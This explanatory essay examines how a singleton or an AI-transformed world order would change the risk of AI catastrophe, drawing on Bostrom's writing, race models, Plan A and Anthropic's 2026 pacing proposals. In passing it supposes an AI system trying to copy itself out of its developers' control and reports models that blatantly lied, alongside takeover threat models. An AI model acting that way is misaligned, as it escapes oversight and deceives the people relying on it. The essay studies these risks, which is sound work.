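# How a single dominant actor, or a world already transformed by AI, would change the risk of AI catastrophe

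## What a singleton and a transformed world order are

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that AI leads to human extinction or to the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Most estimates of that risk assume a world much like today's, in which rival companies and rival states compete to build the most capable systems. But by the time the most dangerous systems arrive, one government, alliance or machine might already hold supreme power over the world. Or earlier, weaker AI might have transformed the economy, the military balance and the politics of every country. Either change could greatly raise or lower the probability of catastrophe.

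### Bostrom's singleton

A world under one supreme power is usually called a singleton. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the word from set theory, where it means a set with only one member, and used it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005) for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The opposite is a multipolar world, where several independent powers exist and none can impose its will on the rest.

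A singleton must have no possible rival within reach, however large it is. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within reach. But several singletons could coexist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect one another.

Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic and a world dictatorship. A superintelligent machine, meaning one that far outperforms the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, would also qualify if no other entity could threaten its existence or thwart its plans. So would an "upload", a human mind copied into a computer and then enhanced, if it came to dominate the world. A singleton could also exist without a ruler. If every sufficiently advanced culture came to hold fundamentally the same values, those values, together with everyone who held them, would count as one agency.

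The oddest case is a moral code that enforces itself. Suppose the code tells its followers to favour other followers. Once enough people have adopted it and can tell who complies, holdouts lose out and joining becomes the self-interested choice, so the code spreads until everyone follows it. Bostrom adds that the code must prescribe enough to produce coordinated, goal-directed behaviour at the level of world society, so a universal habit of keeping promises would presumably not qualify.

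World government is therefore only one type of singleton. A machine singleton might enforce a few background rules, such as a guarantee of security, and otherwise go almost unnoticed. A singleton can also be internally diverse, as a liberal democracy can. The entry on the term on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, gives the loose requirement that humanity behave roughly like a coherent agent.

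Every kind of singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, in which each party follows its own interest and all of them end up worse off. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* (2002) used the term in discussing a less familiar problem, a future in which digital minds copy themselves almost instantly and compete for resources. Minds that spend some of their resources on things people value, such as play, would be outcompeted by minds that spend everything on growth. One society could tax the minds that only grow to protect the rest, but neighbouring societies without the tax would eventually outcompete it. The tax may only work in a world with one independent agent at the highest level.

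Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton. He points to a long trend towards larger political units, from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nation states and international bodies. He also expects better surveillance and lie detection to help a singleton form, though wider use of cryptography could hinder some kinds. This is weak support for a forecast, because the trend has not yet reduced several great powers to one. Bostrom's "eventually" also sets no date, and a singleton that forms in three centuries has no bearing on AI systems that companies build in the next ten years.

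### A verified treaty as a test case

The definition is easy to apply to a world dictatorship and harder to apply to close cooperation between rivals. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, released in July 2026 (Axios, *First look*, 2026), proposes a verified deal between the United States and China to slow the development of superintelligence. Such a deal would be a good test of the definition if both governments signed it and kept to it.

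There is some case for calling the deal described in the Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing Plan A* a singleton. Auditors in data centres and chip factories would let the United States be confident that at least 98.5% of China's chips are at sites open to American inspection, and China would have the same assurance about American chips. Each side could also destroy the other's computing power if the deal broke down. The deal would therefore have both the monitoring and the enforcement that the self-enforcing moral code needs.

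A looser reading of the term would also help. In the comments under Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one reader suggested that a singleton could be a specialist that only holds off harmful evolutionary pressures. A treaty that governed only AI would be similarly specialized. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to the reader that such a limited singleton would not be very important, and that he was not sure what it would mean.

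The case against is better. In their introduction to a podcast interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, Rodriguez and Cox (2026) explain that each country would regulate its own companies and everyone could verify what the others were doing, with no single global regulator. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, adds that the plan contains no procedure for settling disputes between governments over what to prohibit, so they would bargain, threaten and, as a last resort, destroy each other's chips. One of the plan's co-authors replied that the proposal was "relatively structureless" and accepted that nations would have to muddle through case by case, but maintained that this would still be a significant improvement on the status quo.

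So Plan A gives no agency either of Bostrom's two powers. No authority stands above the two governments, and either of them can wreck the deal, which relies on that threat to make both sides comply. The deal leaves taxes and borders unchanged. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes Plan A as, at the most basic level, an arms control deal, which seems right. The United States and the Soviet Union signed several such deals and remained rivals. A world under Plan A would likewise still be multipolar, though it would have solved one coordination problem.

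The answer would change if the treaty set up a body whose rulings bound both countries and which neither could leave. The LessWrong critic doubts that the two countries could agree on such a body, because any procedure acceptable to one would tend to be unacceptable to the other. An estimate of the risk of catastrophe under a US–China deal is therefore not an estimate of the risk under a singleton.

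### What counts as an AI catastrophe

An existential catastrophe is human extinction or the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Bostrom (2012), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, sorts these catastrophes into four classes. Humanity may go extinct early. It may survive but never reach technological maturity, which he calls permanent stagnation. It may reach maturity in a form that is dismal and beyond repair. Or it may reach maturity with good prospects and later ruin them.

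A dictatorship becomes an existential catastrophe only through lock-in, meaning that it has become practically impossible to reverse. Bostrom's 2002 paper classes a Nazi-style Reich lasting a decade as extremely horrible but endurable, because humanity could eventually recover.

An AI-mediated existential catastrophe is one in which AI systems are a necessary part of the cause, whether or not they act against their makers. A war that ended civilisation for good would qualify if it began because an automated command system misread a warning signal. So would a permanent world dictatorship that could not survive without AI surveillance. If a world government banned advanced AI forever and civilisation stagnated as a result, Bostrom would count the stagnation as an existential catastrophe, but it would not be AI-mediated. A singleton could therefore bring the risk from AI close to zero without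 making humanity's future any safer overall.

AI-mediated catastrophes come about in several ways, and a singleton does not affect them all alike:

- **AI takeover.** Misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals their developers or users did not intend, gain lasting control over humanity's future.
- **Human misuse.** People use AI that obeys them to cause destruction, for instance by fighting a war with new weapons or engineering a pandemic.
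- **Dictatorship maintained with AI.** A ruler or small group uses AI to take power or to keep it for good. Bostrom described one version in 2002, in which a few people control the first superintelligence and select its goals.
- **Slow loss of human influence.** Nobody seizes anything. Firms and governments hand more and more work and judgement to AI because it is cheaper or better, until institutions no longer depend on people and people can no longer redirect them.

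Definitions of "misuse" vary. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, applies the term to every catastrophe in which human decisions are the main cause. This includes war, totalitarianism and "decay", in which AI makes civilisation more fragile without any single decisive disaster. Martin draws on a 2019 survey in which researchers, going by medians, put around 40% of the probability on war, misuse and "other" scenarios. Their median confidence in their answers was only 2 out of 7. Even if the 40% is only a rough figure, an analysis limited to takeover would leave out too much of the risk.

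A world government could outlaw private AI projects and monitor every data centre to enforce the ban. War between great powers would be impossible with only one power left, and a terrorist group would struggle to train or steal a dangerous model. But the same surveillance and enforcement could keep the government's leaders in office indefinitely. Martin treats this as a separate scenario, in which surveillance that is necessary against rogue actors with dangerous AI suffers "mission creep" and becomes permanent. The online essay *Singleton* similarly concludes that world government would reduce most of the large existential risks, but that a stable tyranny would itself be an existential risk.

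Bostrom explains why tyranny would be worse in a singleton than in an ordinary state. When one country adopts a ruinous system, rivals overtake it or intervene, some of its people emigrate, and technology and political examples arrive from other countries. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, because there would be no societies outside it. He allows that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself to reduce this hazard.

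It is hard to tell whether a singleton would make a slow loss of human influence more or less likely. A singleton could keep people in charge even if that were less efficient, because it would have no competitors to take advantage of the inefficiency. But a government with no foreign rivals and a workforce of machines would need its citizens less than any present state does, whether as workers, taxpayers or soldiers.

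### A world that AI has already changed

A transformed world order is one in which AI has remade the economy, the military balance and politics before the most dangerous systems arrive. In the Plan A scenario, for example, as Rodriguez and Cox describe it, economic output roughly doubles every year and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s, but superintelligence does not arrive until 2040. Kokotajlo expects that today's political factions would be gone by then and that people would be fighting over quite different issues.

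That world is transformed but still multipolar, because many companies in many countries have AI of about the same ability. A singleton could also exist in an untransformed world, if a world state formed by treaty or conquest before advanced AI existed.

AI could also produce the singleton. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a short note from the research organisation Forethought, describes how this could happen. A company, country or coalition builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. The AGI then does the research that improves AI, and if the resulting intelligence explosion is large enough, the project soon has superintelligence. At that point the project may have a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the world completely. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an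 army very quickly, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival system.

Forethought admits that this is speculative. The conclusion depends on how fast, sustained and concentrated the explosion is, and on who is in the lead. A private company is the least likely to rule the world, since its own government starts with far more hard power and could take the company over. If a government project is in the lead, other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts that chipmakers need, to get access to the model.

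The risk depends heavily on when the singleton forms. One that exists before advanced AI can decide whether to build it, when, and after how much testing. One that AI creates comes too late for most of those choices, because the project has already built its systems, under whatever pressure it faced, and they are already aligned or misaligned. In its argument, Forethought assumes that alignment is achievable; without that assumption, the singleton might be the AI itself. Bostrom notes that a singleton that existed in advance could have shared the gains more fairly than one formed when a technological breakthrough puts a single state or elite in control.

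### The comparison, and how to read it

The question is how the probability of catastrophe if there is a singleton, written P(catastrophe | singleton), compares with the probability if the world is multipolar, written P(catastrophe | multipolar world). These are conditional probabilities, and the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a commuter keeps a record over 200 working days. It rains on 40 of them, and she is late on 10 of those 40, so P(late | rain) is 25%. She is late on 8 of the 160 dry days, so P(late | dry) is 5%. Her overall rate is 18 days in 200, or 9%, a figure that fits neither kind of morning. It is the average of the other two, weighted by how often each kind of weather occurs: 0.2 × 25% + 0.8 × 5% = 9%. An overall estimate of AI risk is an average of the same form:

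P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | singleton) × P(singleton) + P(catastrophe | multipolar) × P(multipolar)

The formula holds as long as every possible world fits exactly one of the two categories, so borderline cases such as the treaty must be assigned to one of them. The formula must also specify the date at which a world is classified, because a world may be multipolar when the first dangerous systems appear and a singleton a year later.

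The probabilities here are what Bostrom calls credences, the degree of confidence that an ideally reasonable observer would have on the evidence available now, because nobody can observe many worlds and count how often each outcome occurs. In his example, an empty cave is unsafe to enter as long as you cannot tell whether a hungry lion lives there. He also cautions that if an analysis finds that a disaster has a tiny probability, the chance that the analysis contains a crucial flaw may easily be greater, and most of the risk may come from that possibility. This caution applies to any very low estimate of the risk under a singleton.

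A conditional probability does not show what causes what, either. The commuter is probably late more often on days when she carries an umbrella, but leaving it at home would not get her to work sooner. Suppose catastrophe is rare in worlds where the first AGI project becomes a world government under human control. This is partly because such a government can form only if the project's AI stayed under control, so those worlds had already escaped an early takeover. The low probability of catastrophe would therefore not be a reason to try to build such a government.

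## How competition between developers lowers safety

The main reason to expect less AI risk under a singleton is that it would have no rivals to race. Testing a system, training it carefully and guarding it against theft take time and staff that a developer could otherwise use to make the system more capable. If the first developer to build very powerful AI gains most of the profit or power, every month of caution raises the chance that a rival builds it first. A developer that trusts its own intentions more than its rivals' may even think caution is irresponsible, because it believes that losing would be bad for everyone.

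Each developer also has to guess what the others will do. A company that wants six more months of testing may skip them because it expects its rivals to skip theirs, while the rivals expect the same of it. They might all prefer everyone to test for the extra six months, but no company can make that happen alone.

### The Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) puts this reasoning into a small mathematical model. In the model, n teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is a random number between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so more safety means slower progress. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which works safely with probability equal to that team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

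A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not mind who succeeds, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

The maximum capability, µ, measures how much capability matters compared with skipping precautions. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, so when µ = 2, the gap between the strongest and weakest possible teams is twice the most any team could gain by doing so.

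In a race between five teams with µ = 2 and e = 1, where no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, suppose all five start at complete safety. If one team lowers its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, or 0.005. Winning instead of a safe rival is worth 1 to it, so the expected gain is 0.005. But it would have won one race in five anyway, and those wins now carry an extra 1% risk of disaster, an expected loss of 0.002. The gain exceeds the loss, so every team makes the cut, and then makes another. As safety falls, winning is worth less, because the winner's AI is more likely to fail. At s = 0.4, the expected gain from a further cut has fallen to 0.002, the same as the expected loss, so the teams stop cutting.

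This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The probability of disaster here is 60%. Every team would be better off if all had kept to complete safety, because each would have a 20% chance of winning with an AI that works, compared with 8% in the equilibrium.

With only two teams, neither cuts safety at all. Each would win half the time anyway, so a cut of 0.01 would lose it exactly as much as it gains, 0.005. The general formula for safety in this case is µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1. More teams increase the risk because each is less likely to win and so has less to lose by making its own AI dangerous.

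Armstrong and colleagues also model what happens when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take bigger risks. A team with capability x chooses safety x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team always wins, but it must keep its safety low enough that the second team would not gain by overtaking it with even fewer precautions. This safety level is the strongest team's lead over the second divided by e. At e = 1, a leader ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster, while a leader ahead by 1 or more can choose complete safety.

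For µ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

The risk is lowest when teams don't know any team's capability, including their own, a result that "Racing to the Precipice" describes as surprising. Lower enmity between teams always reduces the risk, and the paper suggests building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects to achieve this. Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than corner-cutting. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team seldom wins against many others. With the relative importance of capability (µ) at 5 and enmity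 (e) at 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and 1.3% with five.

The model is useful for showing which changes raise or lower the risk, but these percentages are not forecasts, because nobody has measured µ or e for real AI developers.

A singleton that controls all AI development is the limiting case, with one team. The formulas do not cover it because each includes a gain from beating a rival. A lone team wins whatever it does, so cutting precautions only hurts it. It therefore chooses complete safety, and the model's risk is zero.

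The model gives a sole developer zero risk because of its assumptions. It assumes that any team can make its AI completely safe by going slowly enough, and that speed is useful only for beating other teams. A real sole developer might not know how to make its AI safe at any speed, and might want it soon for reasons unrelated to competition. The model is therefore a rough guide to how much risk competition adds, but it can't be used to estimate P(catastrophe | singleton).

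The model also assumes that teams choose once, with no chance to watch one another, sign an agreement or learn from a near miss. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model assumes a disaster hurts every team equally. If most of the harm fell on the team responsible, teams would have more reason to be careful.

### What later models change

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the highest score wins, however narrow the margin. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager relax that assumption in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (2023), which models states racing to field a dangerous military technology. They call a race decisive if a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning, and find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

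In their model, states that discover they are far apart in capability compete less, while states that discover they are close compete harder. On balance, a race in which capabilities are public is less risky than one in which each state knows only its own, except when the race is highly decisive. Armstrong and colleagues' finding that more information can increase the danger may therefore apply only to races in which even the smallest lead wins everything.

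A state that knows it is behind its rival may still deploy a technology before learning how to limit its dangers. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models when states do this. In the model, the trailing state holds back unless it catches up with the leader, provided that it is weak or the rivals are only moderately hostile. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the trailing state is capable, it may deploy the technology while still behind. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a laboratory result in line with this.

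*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that even a large danger will not stop the race by itself. A player that stays out of the race still suffers any disaster a rival causes, so the size of the disaster does not affect its choice, and only the fear of coming second does. Two models from 2026 give more hopeful results. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk would stop if and only if their rivals stopped, though poor monitoring turns this into a war of attrition, in which each firm holds out in the hope that the others will quit first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues from a mathematical model that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

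The disagreement seems to be about what a player expects to happen if it stops. Stopping gains nothing if the rival will carry on regardless, but it may save both if the rival will stop too and each can check on the other. Side payments could help. Stafford and Trager's *The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. But when the prize for being first is high, the pact works only if the gap between the two is neither too small nor too large.

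Progress in safety research can make competing developers take more risks, just as better brakes may encourage people to drive faster. A small change to Armstrong and colleagues' model, which is not in their paper, shows how. Suppose a new technique makes skipped precautions a fifth less dangerous, so that the chance of disaster is 0.8 × (1 − s), where s is the level of safety. In the five-team example with no information, each cut in safety now adds less danger, so the teams lower s from 0.4 to 0.15. The probability of disaster rises from 60% to 68%. The technique would lower the risk only if it removed more than 40% of the danger.

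A technique that makes precautions quicker works much better in the same example. If a given level of safety slows development half as much as before, the risk falls from 60% to 20%. A lone developer with no reason to hurry would benefit fully from either technique.

### Competitive pressure in 2026

The model predicts that when rivals can see one another's progress, the leader will spend about as much on safety as its lead allows. The AI company Anthropic seems to have behaved roughly this way in late 2026. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company delayed the start of training for its next models by at least six weeks to protect them better against theft and improve their alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capability work to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Its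 chief executive, Dario Amodei, called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart".

Anthropic also adopted a waiting period. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), a Reuters report, presents the difference as a sign of pressure from investors and from the race. This interpretation is plausible, since Anthropic had listed its shares on the stock market that same month. Amodei described the 14 days as an experiment that might grow longer. The mathematician Olle Häggström wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that the offer was so inadequate it nearly left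 him speechless.

People at the companies give more direct evidence when they explain their choices. In Fortune (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, explained why the company loosened its safety policy by saying it "wouldn't actually help anyone" to stop training models alone while competitors pressed ahead. The new policy commits Anthropic to matching its rivals' safety efforts, so its precautions now depend partly on theirs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, as saying, "To survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race." The article also reports pressure against a slowdown, because roughly 40% of the stock market depends on hopes for AI and some fear that an American slowdown would give China the lead.

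Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law, which forbids many agreements between competitors, might prevent companies from pausing AI development together even when they want to.

Amodei's answer is for governments to set the pace of AI development. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, proposed three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators employee-level access. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit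 on AI that improves AI, and a general power to pace development.

Such a law would directly change the incentives in the model, because a company that cut its safety below the legal minimum would no longer gain speed by doing so, at least if inspectors could catch it. The United States could impose this law without dominating the world, because it already has authority over its own companies. No government has the same authority over both American and Chinese developers, so the third step is much harder.

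Amodei also maintains that competition can raise standards, in what he calls a "race to the top". As an example, he says he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies soon take an interest in the same practices. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argues that Anthropic pushes other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety, and that this is not worthwhile if even the best current standards are far too low. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that the company proposing to slow the race is the one winning it. The recruitment example shows that competitors copy some safety practices, though presumably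 they most readily copy those that require little money or effort.

### One Western project

A government could also end the domestic race by leaving only one developer. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Davidson and Hadshar consider a scenario in which the US government merges the existing Western projects or shuts down all but the leader. A single project would then do all the pre-training, the large first stage of building a model.

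Western companies would then stop racing each other. Davidson and Hadshar think the gain might be modest, because regulation could restrain several companies almost as well and competition also encourages companies to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research and sell safer products.

Davidson and Hadshar think the overall effect of centralisation on the race with China is unclear, though their best guess is that racing would intensify. They expect a country with a bigger lead to race less, since it has more room to slow down later. Pooling all Western computing power might lengthen the American lead. But China might respond by centralising too, perhaps more efficiently, and might try harder to steal the American model or to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. The project could also become bureaucratic and less inventive. And if the government had justified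 the project as a way to beat China, pausing at the crucial moment would be politically harder. Davidson and Hadshar lean against centralisation, mainly because it would concentrate power.

Armstrong and colleagues' model roughly illustrates why merging one country's developers might barely reduce the risk. When every team knows every team's capability, five teams with an enmity of 0.5 (a measure of how much each minds another winning) face a 45% risk, and two teams with an enmity of 1 face 42%. Replacing several companies with two states that fear losing to each other much more than the companies did could therefore leave the risk almost unchanged.

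One commenter argued that Davidson and Hadshar had missed the most important consideration, that centralisation would greatly slow progress and so leave more time to solve alignment. Others disputed the history, pointing out that the Manhattan Project moved fast but hardly any Western work on an atomic bomb had come before it. Research on fusion power slowed after one design won most of the funding, and commenters disagreed over whether to blame centralisation or the materials and electronics of the day. In reply, Davidson and Hadshar accepted that they had treated slowness only as a threat to the American lead. They added that bureaucracy that slowed everything and reduced competence would be a bad way to gain time, because reducing risk requires competence too.

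Another critic said that regulation strict enough to stop companies racing would amount to centralisation, since a central body would decide who could train what. The paper uses "centralisation" only for a single project with sole control, and it favours strict regulation of several projects. The same distinction matters for singletons, because a world government could license many competing developers and set the same safety rules for all of them.

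The same critic, who had seen no race to the top on safety, later pointed out that companies had released models that blatantly lied and that customers kept using them. Someone who appears to be one of the authors agreed that this was discouraging and reported growing worry about race dynamics, but still thought that two projects were probably better than one, and probably also better than six. Some commenters worried about who would be in charge, and one predicted that President Trump would appoint somebody who neither understood nor cared about the dangers. Others argued that more projects mean more chances of building a misaligned system, even if nobody is racing.

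One commenter asked why there should not be a single global project. The authors thought the United States and China were very unlikely to agree to one, but considered the case for it stronger than the case for a Western project. The US government can regulate a race between American companies, but nobody can regulate a race between the United States and China. This is also the best argument that a single dominant actor would reduce the risk, since it would affect competition most where no existing government has authority.

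### Whether a singleton would still hurry

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) defines racing as acting mainly to get AGI sooner than other actors. A single dominant actor cannot race against outsiders in this sense, but people within it might still compete, and its leaders might be impatient.

Forethought's paper mentions that teams inside a single project may also race one another. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this rivalry is much less dangerous if the teams are mostly content for a colleague to win. With five teams, µ = 2 and every team's capability known to all, the risk is 12% at an enmity of 0.1 and 67% at an enmity of 1. But officials within a government may want to beat one another as much as companies do if budgets, careers or the succession to the leadership depend on which ministry finishes first. The singleton's advantage is that its leadership can make every team take the same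 precautions, provided the teams cannot hide what they are doing.

Leaders who fear losing power have a different reason to hurry. A singleton's leaders can still be replaced, even though the singleton itself can, by Bostrom's definition, prevent any threat to its supremacy. A president facing an election, or a dictator who distrusts his generals, might want AI police and soldiers before a domestic opponent could act. This motive would probably be strongest soon after the singleton formed and would fade if its leaders became confident of their position.

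The desire for AI's benefits would not fade in the same way. Amodei gives three reasons against stopping AI development: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe AI is possible. Only the first depends on having rivals. In his September essay, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. A world government led by people who felt the same would face daily pressure from patients who could not wait for cures.

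The one-team model can include this impatience. Suppose the delay needed for complete safety would reduce the AI's value to the sole developer by a fraction d, and partial safety would reduce it proportionally less. The developer then does best by choosing the safety level s that maximises s × (1 − ds), the chance of success multiplied by the value left after the delay. If d is a half or less, it chooses complete safety. Above that, it chooses s = 1/(2d). For example, an ageing ruler who hopes AI will extend his life might lose 80% of its value to him by waiting, and he would choose a safety level of 0.625, with a 37.5% risk of disaster. In this simple version, a sole developer accepts less than complete safety only if it is very impatient, and a leader who cares about future generations as well as living ones should be less impatient.

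A leader might also hurry because he underestimates the danger. He would no longer have competitors with the expertise to spot a fault in his system and a commercial reason to publicise it. His own scientists might see the problem, but they would have to contradict the only employer in their field.

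## Whether one AI project or many gives more chances of failure

Even if no developer were in a hurry, the number of AI projects would affect the risk. Each extra project might build a dangerous system, but it might also build a safe one that helps contain dangerous ones. Which possibility matters more depends largely on how many failures it takes to cause a catastrophe.

Suppose each of n projects has a probability p of producing a badly misaligned system, and the projects fail independently, so one failure doesn't make another more likely. If any single failure would cause a catastrophe, humanity is safe only if all n projects succeed, which has probability (1 − p)^n. The probability of catastrophe is then 1 − (1 − p)^n. If one working system is enough to contain the rest, a catastrophe happens only when every project fails, which has probability p^n.

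With p = 10%, both formulas give a 10% risk for a single project. With two projects, the risk is 19% if either failure is fatal and 1% if both must fail. With five, it is 41% if any one failure is fatal and 0.001% if all five must fail. In an intermediate case, with three projects where any two failures would be fatal, the risk is 2.8%.

Real projects would not fail independently, because a flaw in a training method that they all use could ruin them all. The correlation between failures measures this, from 0 for independent failures to 1 for projects that always fail or succeed together. For two projects with p = 10%, it has these effects:

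| Correlation | Risk if either failure is fatal | Risk if both must fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 14.5% | 5.5% |
| 1 | 10% | 10% |

If the failures of two projects are perfectly correlated, having both carries the same risk as having one. Partial correlation is mainly a problem for people relying on a second project as a safeguard. At a correlation of 0.5, the risk that both fail is more than five times what it would be if failures were independent.

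People can also react to the failures they see. *Safety Cases* (2024), which discusses how to justify the safety of advanced AI, describes 1 − (1 − p)^n as a naive model for this reason. If developers caught an AI system trying to copy itself out of their control, they would probably watch all similar systems more closely or, in the extreme case, shut them all down. Suppose each attempt has a 10% chance of success. With five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 41%, but if the first failure prevents any further attempts, the risk stays at 10%. Rival companies and states would get this benefit only if they told one another about their failures and all responded.

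A single project can also fail more than once. *Against racing to AGI* argues that the risks could recur at different stages of development, including long after AGI exists. A sole developer that trained ten generations of AI, each with a 2% risk, would face an overall risk of about 18%.

Two groups could also create a danger together that neither created alone. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives an example in which one group deploys an AI system that manages machine-learning development but lacks some key ability, and another group publishes an algorithm. The system learns about the algorithm, uses it to gain the missing ability and becomes too powerful for humanity to stop. Neither formula counts this kind of failure, because no single project causes it. An authority over both groups might have noticed the combination.

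### The unilateralist's curse

Developers who all want the best for humanity may still disagree about whether a system is safe enough to build. If each can act alone, the most optimistic one decides for everybody. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) give the example of twenty countries that could each cool the planet by releasing sulphate particles. Nineteen decide against it, but the temperature drops for all of them because one goes ahead.

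In this model, an initiative has a true value V. Each agent estimates V with some random error and acts if its estimate is above zero. Suppose V is −1, so the initiative is harmful, and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Each agent then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the initiative worthwhile. The probability that at least one of N agents acts is 1 − (1 − 0.16)^N, which is about 50% for four agents and 58% for five.

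This model assumes that the agents are not selfish or racing each other, and that their errors are not biased towards acting. A large group's average estimate is usually accurate, which is why majority votes can work well, but its highest estimate becomes more exaggerated as the group grows. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that AI development may have this structure, in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome.

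A singleton would remove the curse by taking the decision away from everyone else. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) show that even an arbitrary rule would work, such as letting the tallest person decide. With five agents, that rule would cut the chance of the harmful initiative from 58% back to 16%. They add that it does not protect against the tallest person's errors and biases, and the same is true of a world government.

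The curse can be reduced without a single ruler. *Rational unilateralists aren’t so cursed*, a post on LessWrong, points out that the curse depends on agents naively following their own impressions. Its example is a group of scientists, each deciding whether to write a paper that might be dangerous. A rational scientist realises that her choice matters only if nobody else writes the paper, and that the fact that the others haven't written it is evidence that they think it harmful. With 15 scientists whose impressions are each right 75% of the time, one who likes the idea should write the paper only about 15% of the time.

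By the post's formulas, a harmful paper would then be published about 43% of the time, compared with 99% if everyone followed their own impression. A majority vote would be wrong only about 2% of the time. AI companies would have to be unusually thoughtful and public-spirited to hold back in this way without a vote. But the post cites evidence that firms in federal auctions allow for a similar problem, the "winner's curse", in which the highest bidder is usually the one who has most overestimated the prize's value.

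A world of several powers also has the reverse problem, because one of them can block something that all the others want. Bostrom and colleagues mention the vetoes of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In their model, if four agents all had to approve an initiative, one with a value of −1 would go ahead less than once in a thousand times, but one with a value of +1 would fail half the time. Requiring four governments to all approve the training of a dangerous AI system would therefore be very safe, but requiring them to all approve a treaty against training it would be much less safe.

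### More draws from an urn

One reply to Davidson and Hadshar's paper for Forethought compares AI development to drawing from an urn of possible AI systems, some aligned and some misaligned. Each project draws from the urn, so more projects mean more chances of drawing a misaligned system. The image comes from Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", in which humanity keeps inventing technologies without knowing whether the next one will be ruinous.

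Racing would make this worse, since hurried developers would build new systems more often and each system would be more likely to be misaligned. The commenter distinguishes the argument from the unilateralist's curse, which comes from differences of opinion. Five developers could agree that each new system carries a 5% risk, and building one each would still create a combined risk of 23% if the risks were independent.

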